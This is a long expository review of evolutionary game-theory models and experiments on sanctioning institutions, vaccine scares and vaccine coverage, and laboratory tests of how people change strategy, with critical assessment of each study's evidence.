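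### Strategies that modelers leave out

García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, extended the model of Sigmund and colleagues to allow *antisocial* funds, through which free riders fine contributors. If people couldn't see which funds existed before they acted, antisocial funds never became common, but they still helped free riders spread, which reduced cooperation by about 6%.

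The result changed when people could see the funds and react to them. A mixture emerged in which 23% of people paid for a fund against free riders, and the other 77% contributed only when such a fund was present. One payer was enough to set up the fund in a group of five. With the same contribution and fee as in the earlier example, a payer always earns 1.3. The others earn 2 if at least one of their four partners has paid, which happens 65% of the time, and nothing otherwise, so they also average 1.3.

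In this mixture, 73% of groups have a fund. If a fund needs two payers, the share of payers rises to 43%, and 72% of groups have a fund. The mixture doesn't need fines on non-payers or an option to stay out. Sigmund and colleagues found both necessary because people in their model couldn't make their contributions depend on whether a fund existed. Antisocial funds can't invade the mixture because their supporters would pay more in fines than they saved by not contributing.

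García and Traulsen (2025) show in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that the outcome of peer punishment depends on who may punish whom. Cooperation does well with the usual four strategies, where only contributors can punish and only free riders can be punished. It does equally well with nine strategies, where any participant may punish any other. It collapses with 24 strategies, where people who stay out of the game can also punish and be punished.

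García and Traulsen argue that modelers shouldn't exclude a behavior just because hardly anyone shows it, since a rare strategy can still open a path from one common strategy to another, and a good model should explain why a behavior is rare. Rarity is a weak objection here anyway, because free riders in laboratory experiments do sometimes punish contributors. Whether outsiders can punish or be punished depends on the case being modeled. For example, people who stay at home can hardly fine members of a hunting party whose efforts they never saw.

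### Voting with one's feet

Institutions can also spread because people move to the groups that have them. Gavrilets and Currie list migration alongside conquest and imitation as ways one group's rules replace another's. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) tested this with 84 participants in groups of 12. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose between a community with sanctions and one without. They then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them among the community's members. Everyone received another 20 tokens, which members of the community with sanctions could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on punishing someone cost that person three.

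In the first round, 63% chose the community without sanctions. By the last round, 93% had chosen the one with sanctions, where they contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens on average and earned 51.4, close to the maximum of 52 possible from contributions alone. The few in the other community contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. They preregistered three criteria, based on the share of people who chose sanctions, contributions and earnings. Five laboratories met all three. In Oxford only 64% chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the earnings advantage was not statistically significant. The initial reluctance to choose sanctions did not replicate in any laboratory, as more than half of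 participants chose them in the first round.

### Fund or peers

Two further experiments tested the model of Sigmund and colleagues more directly. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) put 100 people into groups of five. After practice games, each group played 25 rounds with peer punishment, a punishment fund (which the experimenters called "police") or both. Players could contribute €0.50 to a project that multiplied contributions by 3.1, or stay out and receive €0.40. From round 11 on, second-order free riders paid the same fines as free riders.

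When only peer punishment was available, this change had no significant effect, as the model predicts. When only a fund was available, players rarely paid into it before the change, also as predicted. Afterwards more players paid, free riding fell and average earnings dropped by about a third. In groups with both systems, a majority of players paid into the fund in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and in none of those rounds did three or more players use peer punishment.

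The model was wrong about peer punishment, however. It predicts that peer punishers dominate when second-order free riders go unpunished, but under that condition, people in the groups with both systems used the fund slightly more than peer punishment. With peer punishment alone, a majority of players punished in only 27% of the last ten rounds. The low figure is partly a measurement problem, because willing punishers do nothing when they see no free riders. Fines on non-payers always came after ten rounds without them, so practice may also have affected the results, although the same change had little effect in the groups with peer punishment alone.

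*The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by testing the two kinds of fund on different people. In the experiment, 238 students in Vienna played 50 rounds in 18 groups. In each round, players chose between a game without punishment, one with peer punishment, one with a fund, and staying out. The fund fined only free riders in nine of the groups, and in the other nine it also fined players who did not pay into it.

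| | Fund fines only free riders | Fund also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the fund, round 1 | 31% | 36% |
| Chose the fund, round 50 | 19% | 63% |
| Chose peer punishment, round 1 | 56% | 55% |
| Chose peer punishment, round 50 | 48% | 33% |
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Decisions to contribute, all rounds | 49% | 88% |

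As predicted, the fund succeeded only where it fined non-payers. Where it didn't, players who chose the fund game paid into it in 54 of 1,149 decisions. Peer punishment did better than predicted when it competed with a fund that fined non-payers, and worse than predicted when it competed with one that didn't. Without those fines, six of nine groups never settled on any system, and players in the game with peer punishment chose to punish in only 12% of decisions.

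The predicted loss of efficiency hardly appeared. When the fund fined non-payers, players earned an average of 4.46 units a round in the fund game and 4.49 in the peer punishment game. Players in the peer punishment game could have earned 5 if everyone had contributed, but free riding and the cost of punishing reduced their earnings.

### Did people copy what paid?

Zhang and colleagues showed players the payoff of every strategy in their group after each round and gave them 15 seconds to choose the next game. Of 2,850 switches, 71% were to a strategy that had just earned more and 60% were to the best one. Players who already had the best payoff kept their strategy 86% of the time. Zhang and colleagues classified 79% of players as social learners, defined as players who switched to a strategy that had earned more or stayed with the best one in at least 90% of their decisions.

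The published counts are slightly inconsistent. Of 2,850 switches, 949 came from players who already had the best payoff, which leaves 1,901 that could have been improvements, yet 2,012 are reported as moves to a better strategy. A larger problem is the lack of a benchmark. Players whose strategy has just earned the least will move up whatever they pick, so even random switching would produce many improvements. Players who ignored everyone else and abandoned strategies that had disappointed them would also look much like social learners.

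The migration experiment fits simple copying less well. Before the fifth round, members of the community with sanctions earned 36.7 tokens a round and the others earned 42.6. Participants saw average earnings in both communities, so copying the more profitable choice would have favored the community without sanctions. Yet enough people stayed in the community with sanctions to make sanctions profitable later. In the Valencia replication, the community with sanctions earned less for about ten rounds, but 92% of participants ended up in it. Perhaps they expected contributions to rise, or wanted to punish free riders and were willing to pay for it.

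### Ready-made institutions

These results depend on the prices the experimenters chose. Lo Iacono and colleagues call the values they had to copy rather arbitrary, and ask how expensive punishment can become before people abandon it. In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, raising the fee from 0.7 to above 1 would make the fund less attractive than staying out. Traulsen and colleagues reply that they made the fund inefficient on purpose, because otherwise they couldn't have told whether people preferred the stable system or the profitable one.

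Cooperation can also depend on whom a fund punishes first. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* reports an experiment in which a fund didn't always have enough money to punish everyone. Cooperation took hold when the fund first punished people who hadn't paid into it. Few people then refused to pay, so money was left to punish free riders. When the fund punished free riders first, too few people paid and it ran short. The order made no difference when the fund had plenty of money.

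Zhang and colleagues also excluded revenge, which can turn peer punishment into feuds, and corrupt officials, who can ruin a fund. They note that nobody can opt out of some common problems, such as climate change. In their experiment, though, staying out mattered less than in the model. Where the fund fined non-payers, players stayed out in only 0.4% of decisions, because their groups never went through the collapse that non-participants rescue groups from in the model.

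These experiments therefore don't test the start-up problem. The fund was available from the first round, with its fees and fines already set, and about a third of the students in Vienna chose it immediately. In *Self-organized institutions in evolutionary dynamical-systems game* (Itao and Kaneko, 2025), simulated people have no ready-made institution to choose. Pairs share a resource that regrows, and each person decides when to harvest based on the state of the resource and both partners' wealth. Over many generations, people came to hold back when they were rich and to harvest when only their partner was rich. Harvesting at those times hurt greedy partners, but it also did some harm to the harvesters. Later they took turns. So a punishment rule can develop without anyone offering it, at least between two people who can see each other's wealth.

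Testing the threshold would require a different experiment. A fund could start operating only after a set number of players had paid, and the experimenters could vary that number after a group had fallen into free riding.

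## Vaccine scares in England and Wales

In the punishment experiments, the researchers set the payoffs. Public records show what people chose but not what each choice was worth to them, so researchers have to infer the payoffs from how a strategy's share rises or falls. One of the most thorough attempts to do this with an evolutionary model concerns two vaccine scares in England and Wales, in the 1970s and around 2000.

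### What a rising share reveals

Suppose that people copy one another at rate κ and that one of two strategies always pays Δ more than the other. As in Raab and Liu's model of qualifications, the log odds of using the better strategy then change at a rate set by the payoff difference:

d/dt ln(x/(1 − x)) = κΔ.

Because the payoff difference Δ is constant, the log odds of the strategy's share rise in a straight line. If the share grows from 10% to 50% in four years, the log odds go from −2.20 to 0, a slope of about 0.55 a year. People might compare payoffs once a year and gain 0.55 by switching, or compare them ten times a year and gain 0.055. Both produce the same curve, so data on shares identify only the product of the copying rate and the payoff difference. To separate the two, a researcher needs an independent estimate of one.

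Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2019), in *Dynamic Influence on Replicator Evolution for the Propagation of Competing Technologies*, added data on factors that plausibly change payoffs. They modeled competition between Android phones and iPhones over 33 quarters, from early 2009 to early 2017, ignoring all other phones. Payoffs depended on the average price of each kind of phone and on research spending by Apple and Samsung. They assumed that a price cut or an investment works the same way for both sides, which left at most eight coefficients to estimate. They tried whole numbers from −4 to 4 for each and kept the combination that best matched the first 26 quarters.

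For the remaining seven quarters, the model's mean squared error was 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, so it typically missed Android's share by about half a percentage point. This was easier than forecasting, because Bolluyt and Comaniciu gave the model the actual prices and investments for those quarters. Prices and investments also changed little near the end and the market was settling down, so predicting no change might have done nearly as well. They didn't compare the model with that prediction or with a simple S-shaped curve in their report.

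The fitted coefficients have the expected signs, with investment making a company's own phones more attractive and higher prices making them less so. Their sizes have no absolute meaning, since the researchers rescaled all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. When they held prices and investments at their 2009 levels, Android still came to dominate, but with a smaller share.

### Two scares

In 1974, British media began reporting alleged dangers of the whole-cell vaccine against whooping cough (pertussis). Coverage, the share of children who complete a vaccination course by their second birthday, fell from about 80% to 30% in roughly five years, and large epidemics followed. Coverage didn't reach 91% until 1992. The scare about the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine began in 1998 with a false claim that it caused autism. Coverage fell much less and the outbreaks were smaller, but by 2008 measles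 was endemic again.

The log odds of vaccinating against whooping cough fell by about 0.45 a year during the decline and rose by about 0.23 a year from 1978 to 1992. The log odds would rise if parents feared the vaccine less or feared the disease more, so coverage figures alone can't show which change caused the recovery.

Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, used case reports to separate them. Vaccine coverage took four or five years to reach its lowest point, even though media attention had been intense from the start. They attributed this delay to parents learning from other parents, which means refusal takes time to spread.

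### Parents, infections and perceived risk

In their model, parents either vaccinate or don't. Vaccinating has a perceived cost c_v. Not vaccinating has a perceived cost c_i if the child is infected, and parents judge the chance of infection by the number of current cases L, as mL. Parents meet one another at rate s and follow the pairwise proportional imitation rule from the first section, with proportionality constant θ. If x is the share of parents who vaccinate,

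dx/dt = sθx(1 − x)(c_i mL − c_v).

Five unknown constants appear here, but the data can determine only two combinations of them. With κ = sθc_i m and ω = c_v/(mc_i), the equation becomes

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(L − ω).

So ω is the number of cases at which parents are indifferent. It measures how dangerous the vaccine seems relative to the disease, and κ measures how quickly parents react.

The researchers fitted the model in two stages. In stage one, L was the number of cases that doctors had actually reported. In stage two, a standard epidemic model generated the infections. Let S be the share of the population who can catch the disease and I the share who are infectious. Then

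dS/dt = μ(1 − ex) − μS − βSI − τS

dI/dt = βSI + τS − γI − μI

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(I − ω)

Here μ is the birth and death rate, e the effectiveness of the vaccine, β the transmission rate, γ the recovery rate and τ the rate of infection from outside. For measles, transmission varied with the seasons, and parents responded to infections after a delay because many postponed vaccination instead of refusing it.

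At a rest point where some parents vaccinate and others don't, I must equal ω. Perceived vaccine risk thus sets the level of disease, and coverage adjusts to produce it. Take a ten-day infection, a 50-year lifespan and an infected person who would infect ten others if nobody were immune. Without infections from outside, a fully effective vaccine eliminates the disease once coverage exceeds 90%. In the model, coverage settles at

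x = 0.9 − 1,826ω.

Coverage settles at 72% if parents are indifferent between vaccinating and not when one person in 10,000 is infectious, and at 35% if they are indifferent when three are. It reaches 90% only if parents see no risk in the vaccine, so voluntary vaccination can't eliminate the disease because of the free-rider problem described in the previous section. If parents react quickly, the rest point can be unstable, and coverage and infections then follow a limit cycle.

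To represent a scare, Bauch and Bhattacharyya made ω change over time. It starts at a normal level, rises to σ times that level and later returns. They tried five shapes for this curve:

1. a sudden jump, then a steady decline
2. a sudden jump, a plateau, then a sudden drop
3. a sudden jump, a plateau, then a steady decline
4. a steady rise, a plateau, then a sudden drop
5. a steady rise, a plateau, then a steady decline

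The simplest shapes have three adjustable parameters, and the last has five. None of the shapes comes from a theory of how fear spreads or from a survey of parents.

### Twenty models compared

The researchers paired each curve with four models of behavior: the full model, one with copying but no response to disease, one with a response to disease but no copying, and one with neither. They scored all twenty with the corrected Akaike information criterion, or AICc, which rewards a close fit and penalizes adjustable numbers. For a model with K of them, n observations and maximum likelihood 𝓛,

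AICc = 2K − 2 ln 𝓛 + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1),

and lower is better. With 18 yearly observations, the penalty is 7.7 for three adjustable numbers and 15 for five. If errors are normally distributed, the two extra numbers have to cut the sum of squared errors by about a third to be worthwhile.

The full model outperformed the three others under the first four curves, for both vaccines and in both stages. The models with only copying or only a response to disease fitted badly, but they were weak alternatives. Without a response to disease, the published equation is dx/dt = −x(1 − x)ω(t), so coverage can never recover while the vaccine seems at all risky. A fairer version would have given vaccination a constant benefit. The model without copying sets coverage equal to a multiple of current cases minus ω, so coverage swings with every epidemic.

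The model with neither mechanism, x = 1 − ω(t), is a more serious competitor because its coverage mirrors the curve. With the most flexible curve, it scored better than the full model in three of four comparisons. The exception was MMR with simulated infections, where the full model with the simplest curve had the best score of all twenty.

For whooping cough, the evidence that people responded to disease is moderate. A small surge in vaccine coverage followed each of two epidemics between 1982 and 1987, in both the data and the model. A curve that only rises and falls can't explain these surges, although it scored better overall.

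The MMR result is less convincing, although it looks stronger. The full model performed best only when parents responded to simulated measles cases. When they responded to reported cases, the flexible curve did better. The simulated epidemics didn't match the real ones well, because measles was rare until 2008 and its outbreaks depended largely on chance, so Bauch and Bhattacharyya gave the case data little weight in fitting. The small waves in MMR coverage may reflect parents' responses to outbreaks, but the model reproduces them using outbreaks that differ from the real ones.

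### Forecasts from partial data

The same researchers also fitted the model to the early years of each scare and compared its predictions with what happened in the later years. They used the curve with a sudden jump and steady decline, because its slope is fixed from the start and so can be estimated early.

For whooping cough, the model's predictions from data up to 1977 were inaccurate and widely scattered. A large epidemic in 1978 showed how strongly parents reacted to disease. With that year's data added, the model predicted both vaccine coverage and cases fairly well until 1988, although in 1978 it wasn't yet clear that coverage had stopped falling. It predicted the two later surges in coverage, but made them too large and put the first one a year early.

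This is a much harder test than the Android one, since the model had to generate its own epidemics for ten years. It still differs somewhat from a real forecast, because the researchers knew how the scare had ended when they designed the model. They also had to choose how much weight to give coverage and cases, and they acknowledge that choosing well requires experimenting with the data. They made forecasts only with the full model, so it isn't known whether a simpler one would have done as well from 1978 on.

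For MMR, the model predicted poorly until it had data up to 2005, when coverage was already clearly recovering. It then predicted the slowdown in 2006–2007 and coverage in 2009 relatively well. Bauch, in *Statistical challenges and opportunities in modelling coupled behaviour-disease dynamics of vaccine refusal*, later wrote of the same work that the model had shown no predictive power for MMR. That seems the fairer description, because it is easy to predict four more years of a recovery that is already under way.

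### A curve that can fit anything

The main objection to the model concerns the risk curve. Rearranging the equation for parents gives

ω(t) = I(t) − (1/κ) · d/dt ln(x/(1 − x)).

For any copying rate and any history of infections, this formula gives a risk curve ω that reproduces vaccine coverage exactly. If ω could take any shape, the model would fit every possible history, so a good fit would explain nothing. The model can fail to fit the data only because the researchers restricted ω to a few simple shapes.

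Even a restricted curve can compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. Coverage depends only on the difference I − ω, so if the epidemic model produces too many infections, a higher estimate of perceived risk cancels the error. Bauch and Bhattacharyya say that this happened in the early years of the whooping cough scare, when the model overestimated the first epidemic. This affects their estimate that perceived vaccine risk rose 27-fold (95% confidence interval 19 to 35). For MMR the estimate was about fourfold (3.1 to 4.6). Taken literally, a 27-fold rise means that parents at the height of the scare would have been indifferent between vaccinating and not vaccinating only if whooping cough had been 27 times as common as before. No one surveyed parents to check this. The confidence interval accounts for noise in the data but not for errors in the epidemic model.

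The comparison of twenty models partly addresses the objection, because every model of behavior uses the same curve and a better score has to come from copying and the response to disease. Bauch and Bhattacharyya also fitted the full model to ten series of artificial random data. It fitted them worse than it fitted the real MMR data, which suggests that it isn't flexible enough to fit everything.

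The comparison can't settle how much of the decline and recovery came from changing fears alone, because a flexible enough curve will always score best. The researchers acknowledge this and don't use the scores to pick the true model. They claim only that including copying and a response to disease improves the fit, with little or no downside, when the curve is crude. They also tried a simple model in which a rumor spreads like an infection, but it couldn't reproduce the nearly linear fall and recovery in whooping cough vaccination. So the flexible curve may fit well without describing any change that could have happened in parents' minds.

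The forecasts are a better answer, since a curve fixed in 1978 can't be adjusted to match data from 1985. Surveying parents about vaccine safety soon after a scare began would be better still, because researchers could measure the jump in perceived risk instead of fitting it.

A later version of the model adds social norms, with a term δ(2x − 1) that favors whichever choice is more common. When there is no disease, vaccinating then spreads if

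x > (1 + ω/δ)/2.

If the pressure to conform is twice the perceived risk, high coverage sustains itself once more than 75% of parents vaccinate. This could explain why parents keep vaccinating against diseases they never see. But universal vaccination becomes unstable once perceived risk exceeds the pressure to conform.

Bauch describes a test of this idea with tweets about the MMR vaccine before and after the 2014–15 measles outbreak at Disneyland in California. Systems close to a tipping point recover slowly from small disturbances, so their fluctuations grow and last longer. Fluctuations in pro-vaccine tweets generally grew before the outbreak and shrank afterward, as the model predicts. But people who tweet about vaccines aren't a representative sample of parents, and one outbreak isn't enough to tell how often such signals give false alarms. In *Bounded rationality alters the dynamics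 of paediatric immunization acceptance* (2015), Oraby and Bauch found that misjudging probabilities can lead a model population to refuse a cheap and highly effective vaccine, and that social norms can prevent this.

### What a health authority can do

In the models so far, health authorities appear only as the eventual decline in perceived risk. d’Onofrio, Manfredi and Poletti (2012), in *The Interplay of Public Intervention and Private Choices in Determining the Outcome*, gave them a term of their own. In a simple version,

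dx/dt = k(1 − x)[x(I − αx) + G].

I is the perceived risk from the disease, and αx is the perceived risk from the vaccine, which grows with coverage because parents hear about more side effects. G is the authority's effort to inform parents and make vaccination easy. Parents can copy the decision to vaccinate only if others have made it, but the authority can reach every unvaccinated family directly, so vaccination can restart even when coverage is zero.

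The effort G is constant. If there is no disease, coverage settles at √(G/α), or at 100% if G is at least α. Measles disappears if this level exceeds the elimination threshold of about 93%, so the authority needs an effort of about 0.86α.

d'Onofrio and colleagues applied the model to Italy, where 56% of children had the MMR vaccine in 1996, 77% in 2003 and 90% in 2008. During this time the government offered the vaccine free with other childhood vaccines and funded a national campaign. With copying alone, coverage of 90% instead of 56% would require the perceived cost of the vaccine to fall 20-fold, which the researchers consider implausible. With α unchanged, their equation needs an effort of about 0.41α for 77% coverage and 0.77α for 90%.

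The calibration is very weak because it uses only two observations, 1996 and 2008, and assumes that both were rest points. That determines the ratio of G to α, but not how fast parents react. Depending on that speed, the same ratio is compatible with a steady state or with lasting cycles. In one simulation, coverage cycled between 87% and 94% over about ten years. When parents only copied each other, the swings were wider and occurred over more than twenty years. D'Onofrio and colleagues concede that a model in which coverage simply rises over time might fit equally well.

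Italy's later history also doesn't match a constant effort. Over the following decade, several childhood vaccination rates fell below 95%, the level the World Health Organization recommends. More than 5,000 people caught measles in the epidemic that began in 2017, according to *Catch-Up Vaccination Intervention and Study of Infant Vaccine Hesitancy in Health District*. The government responded that year by making vaccination compulsory for children up to 16, enforced by fines and exclusion from nurseries. *Inaction, under-reaction action and incapacity* traces the problem partly to health officials who had concentrated on providing vaccines and assumed parents would keep choosing them.

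Unlike the authority in the model, Italy's eventually reacted to coverage. If an authority sets its effort in proportion to how far coverage is below 95%, the effort fades as coverage approaches that target, so coverage stops short of it. To hold coverage at 93%, where the shortfall is only 2 percentage points, the authority would have to react so strongly that its effort at 56% coverage would be about twenty times the constant effort that would also hold it at 93%. The fading effort resembles that of the AI regulators who stop looking for violations once most developers are safe.

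The model in *Behavioral vaccination policies and game-environment feedback in epidemic dynamics* (Kabir, 2023) comes closer to an institution that reacts. Its variable for public opinion rises when enough people vaccinate and falls otherwise, following the same equation as the resource in the model of Weitz and colleagues. Public opinion determines how much weight people give to the costs of vaccination and infection, and how much to the social rewards of cooperating. *Evolving cognitive environment drives critical transitions in voluntary vaccination dynamics* extends this model to people who interact with neighbors on a grid, and finds sharp boundaries between high and low coverage. Both papers use assumed parameters.

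### Parents who never change their minds

Whooping cough vaccination recovered about half as fast as it had collapsed. Bauch and Bhattacharyya attribute this to fears that faded slowly. *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs* (Fu, Zhuo and Chen, 2025) considers another explanation, hysteresis, in which coverage depends on its own past as well as on current conditions. After a collapse, coverage may stay low even when the vaccine's perceived drawbacks return to a level that used to sustain high coverage.

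In the model, people decide each season whether to get a partly effective vaccine. An epidemic follows, and they then use the Fermi rule to compare their results with someone else's. If the vaccine is 40% effective and each case infects 2.5 others in an unprotected population, the epidemic equations give these chances of infection.

| | Nobody vaccinates | Everybody vaccinates |
|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated person | 89% | 77% |
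| Vaccinated person | 74% | 58% |
| Protection from vaccinating | 15 points | 18 points |

A weak vaccine is worth more when others vaccinate, because it fails most people in a very large epidemic. If the cost of vaccination is 17% of the cost of infection, both universal vaccination and no vaccination are stable. The population stops vaccinating only when the cost rises above 18% and starts again only when it falls below 15%, which produces the hysteresis. A fully effective vaccine, by contrast, is worth less when others vaccinate.

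The childhood measles vaccine is highly effective, so this mechanism can't explain a slow recovery from the MMR scare. Social norms could explain it, because they also produce two stable outcomes. Fu and colleagues also found hysteresis with an 80% effective vaccine, but only when people on a grid copied and infected their immediate neighbors.

They then added people who see an extra cost in vaccination, equal to a tenth of the cost of infection. When 50 such people (2%) on a grid of 2,500 never changed their beliefs, coverage collapsed at less than half the vaccination cost it took without them. Their neighbors, including those with no objection to the vaccine, copied their refusal.

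When beliefs could also spread by copying, the damage was much smaller, even though half the population was averse to the vaccine at the start. Averse people did worse, so the belief lost followers, and in the long run they never made up more than about 6% of the population. Judging by these results, whether opponents of vaccination can change their minds matters more than how many there are at the start.

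Fu and colleagues chose the 2% with reference to a survey in which 7% of respondents rated the preventive benefits of MMR vaccines as low. They didn't fit the other parameters to data or try to reproduce the British scares. Testing for hysteresis would again require surveys, because it means comparing coverage at two times with equal perceived risk, one during the decline and one during the recovery.

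### Coverage in 195 countries

The COVID-19 pandemic prompted many proposals to use such models but few tests of them. In *Optimal governance and implementation of vaccination programmes to contain the COVID-19 pandemic*, Piraveenan, Sawleshwarkar and colleagues (2021) argued that governments should plan vaccination with game theory and simulations of social networks, but they did not fit a model to vaccine uptake.

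The largest recent fit concerns childhood vaccines. Yolusever (2026), in *The herd immunity attractor*, estimated a replicator equation with mutation from the coverage figures that the World Health Organization and UNICEF publish for 195 countries from 1980 to 2025. In the equation,

dx/dt = σx(1 − x)Δ(x) + u(1 − x) − vx,

people copy each other at rate σ, which here has nothing to do with the size of a scare, and Δ(x) is the payoff advantage of vaccinating. Clinics and schools enroll unvaccinated children at rate u whatever their parents think, and children drop out at rate v.

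This form can separate payoffs from routine. Copying has no effect when coverage is 0% or 100%, because everyone does the same thing. The rate of change is therefore u at zero coverage and −v at full coverage. Payoffs affect only how the curve bends between those points, so they are hard to estimate when coverage in most countries stays in a narrow range.

For the first measles dose, Yolusever estimated from 8,019 yearly changes that health systems enroll about 20% of unvaccinated children a year and lose about 4.5% of vaccinated ones. These two rates alone would bring the median country to 82% coverage, and the estimated payoff terms raise this to 88%. But these terms aren't statistically significant, and the measles data don't show that vaccination becomes less attractive as coverage rises.

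That pattern did appear for the vaccine against *Haemophilus influenzae* type b (Hib), which many countries introduced during the period, so their coverage passed through the whole range. The payoff advantage fell as coverage rose and reached zero at 87%, as free riding would predict. It might also have fallen because the most willing parents vaccinated first, leaving the more reluctant ones. The estimates for hepatitis B vaccination, also introduced during the period, had the same signs but were not significant.

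For measles, 74% of countries had a rest point below 92%, the low end of the range needed to stop transmission. After 2019, the median country's rest point fell from 89.1% to 85.8%. Yolusever attributes this to fewer contacts between families and health services, since the estimated dropout rate hardly changed.

Yolusever also calculated that lowering the annual dropout rate by one percentage point would raise the median country's coverage by 2.6 points, while an equal increase in the payoff term would raise it by 0.3 points. Payoffs have little effect at high coverage because x(1 − x) is small. The calculation leaves out the cost of each change, which also affects whether reminders are a better investment than information campaigns.

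The estimates depend on the assumed form of the equation. If parents choose the better option directly instead of copying, their choices could look like routine enrollment in data from a narrow range. The figures for enrollment and dropout are therefore upper limits. The published coverage figures are also smoothed. With data lagged by an extra year to reduce measurement error, the enrollment and dropout rates total 15% a year instead of 25%.

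The fitted equation implies that coverage closes half the gap to its rest point in about two years. In England and Wales, whooping cough vaccination took fourteen years to recover from 30% to 91%. If a similar rate of return applied there, the scare must have lowered the rest point and kept it low for years, as a lasting increase in perceived risk would. Yolusever's equation includes coverage but not cases, so it can't test whether epidemics then helped to bring parents back to vaccination. That test would need yearly case reports for each country as well as the coverage data.

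## Laboratory tests of how people change strategy

Coverage figures show how many parents vaccinate, but not whom each parent copied, if anyone. In a laboratory, researchers can record every choice and payoff, so they can separately test the assumption that a group's strategy frequencies change as the equations predict and the assumption that individuals copy people who earn more. The evidence for the first assumption is much stronger.

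### Cycles in rock-paper-scissors

Classical game theory predicts that rock-paper-scissors players will mix the three options in fixed proportions. Evolutionary models predict that the most common choice will keep rotating, because paper does best when many people play rock, and scissors does best once paper is common.

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, tested how people change strategy in 11 sessions with eight students each. Each student played against the average choice of the whole group and could change strategy at any time during a three-minute period. In the "unstable" game, a tie paid 60, a win 66 or 72, and a loss 0 or 30. In the "stable" game, a tie paid 36, a win 66 or 96, and a loss 24 or 30. In both games, the Nash equilibrium is 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors, with an average payoff of 48.

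In the unstable game, losses are larger than gains, so the replicator dynamics spiral out to the edge, while best replies lead to a limit cycle with an average payoff of 51.1. If people make some errors in choosing the best reply, the limit cycle is smaller, and with enough errors it disappears. In the stable game, best replies lead to a rest point with or without errors.

To measure rotation, the researchers drew a line, called a "tripwire", from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle that represents all possible mixtures of strategies. They counted how often the group's mixture crossed the line in each direction and divided the difference by the total. A value of 1 or −1 means every crossing went the same way, and 0 means no consistent rotation. In the stable game with instant adjustment, the mixture crossed 24.1 times counterclockwise and 5.8 times clockwise in an average period,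 which gives about 0.6.

Groups cycled in the predicted direction, and the cycles reversed when the researchers reversed the order in which strategies beat each other. Swings were larger in the unstable game than in the stable one, but always smaller than in the best-reply limit cycle. Average payoffs in the unstable game were between 48.8 and 50.7. A model of best replies with errors fit these results better than the replicator dynamics did.

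Cycles in the stable game were predicted to die out, but the groups kept circling about 0.1 from the equilibrium. Cason and colleagues show that this can happen if people adjust in large steps. When players had to choose simultaneously every nine seconds, the tripwire detected no significant cycles in the stable game. But a single tripwire can miss rotation elsewhere in the triangle, and scanning the whole triangle reveals significant cycles in that treatment too.

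### Which equation fits the movement

Wang, Chen and Wang (2016), in *Testability of evolutionary game dynamics based on experimental economics data*, compared 15 dynamics with the same data, using the sessions where players could adjust instantly. For each small region of the triangle they computed how fast the group moved and how strongly it rotated around the equilibrium. Of the six dynamics without adjustable parameters, the replicator and best-response dynamics were among the worst. The best was the *projection dynamics*, in which

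dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ − the simple average of the three strategies' payoffs.

A likely reason is that the replicator equation multiplies a strategy's growth by its frequency, so rare strategies grow slowly. The projection dynamics have no such factor. In the experiment, groups moved faster near the edges of the triangle, where at least one strategy is rare.

The students also had little reason to copy anyone. A color map on their screens showed what every possible mixture would currently earn, so they could pick a rare strategy as easily as a common one. The replicator equation might do better where people learn about payoffs only from each other.

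Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenmanifold in Game*, extended the tests to games with a continuous range of choices, such as prices. They divided the range into 10 to 100 intervals and calculated from the replicator equation which cycles should occur around the equilibrium. They tested whether a weighted sum of these cycles matched the rotation observed in six experimental treatments. The sum matched in all 60 combinations of treatment and number of intervals (p < 0.01). The strongest cycle was a single wave moving through the whole range.

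The smallest p-values, some below 10⁻⁸⁰, exaggerate the evidence. With 100 intervals, the regression has 4,950 data points, one for each pair, but they all come from the same few groups of people. The method also can't show that people copy others, because earlier work by the same researchers found the same cycle structure under other dynamics.

### How fast the cycles turn

*Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2 × 2 games* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2012) tested the speed of strategy cycles, which an equation can get wrong even when it predicts their direction correctly. It used data from Selten and Chmura, whose 864 participants played twelve variants of matching pennies. Each group had two populations of four people and played 200 rounds. Play cycled in the predicted direction in all twelve games, and the rotation was statistically significant in eleven. The slowest game averaged 1.3 net cycles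 and the fastest 12. The cycles were about as wide in the last 100 rounds as in the first.

The researchers compared these speeds with two versions of the replicator equation. The *adjusted replicator dynamics* divide a strategy's growth rate by the average payoff φ of its population:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ)/φ.

Under the adjusted equation, a gain of 1 point matters less to people who earn 10 on average than to people who earn 2. Doubling all payoffs doubles the speed of strategy change under the standard equation but doesn't affect it under the adjusted one.

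In the sixth game, the standard equation predicts 0.419 cycles a round, or one cycle every 2.4 rounds. The two populations earn 4.8 and 3.2 on average at the rest point, so near that point the adjustment divides the speed by √(4.8 × 3.2) ≈ 3.9, which gives 0.107 cycles a round. The observed speed was 0.051 cycles a round, or one cycle in about 20 rounds.

Across the twelve games, a regression of observed on predicted speeds had a slope of 0.157 for the standard equation and 0.519 for the adjusted one. A perfect match would have a slope of 1 and no constant term. Both equations ranked the games fairly well but predicted cycles that were too fast.

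The low slope isn't decisive evidence against the standard equation, because theory doesn't fix the time unit. If people compared payoffs about a sixth as often as the equation assumes, the slope would be about 0.16 even with an otherwise correct equation. Vaccine coverage data have the same problem, since researchers can't use them to separate the rate of copying from the payoff gap.

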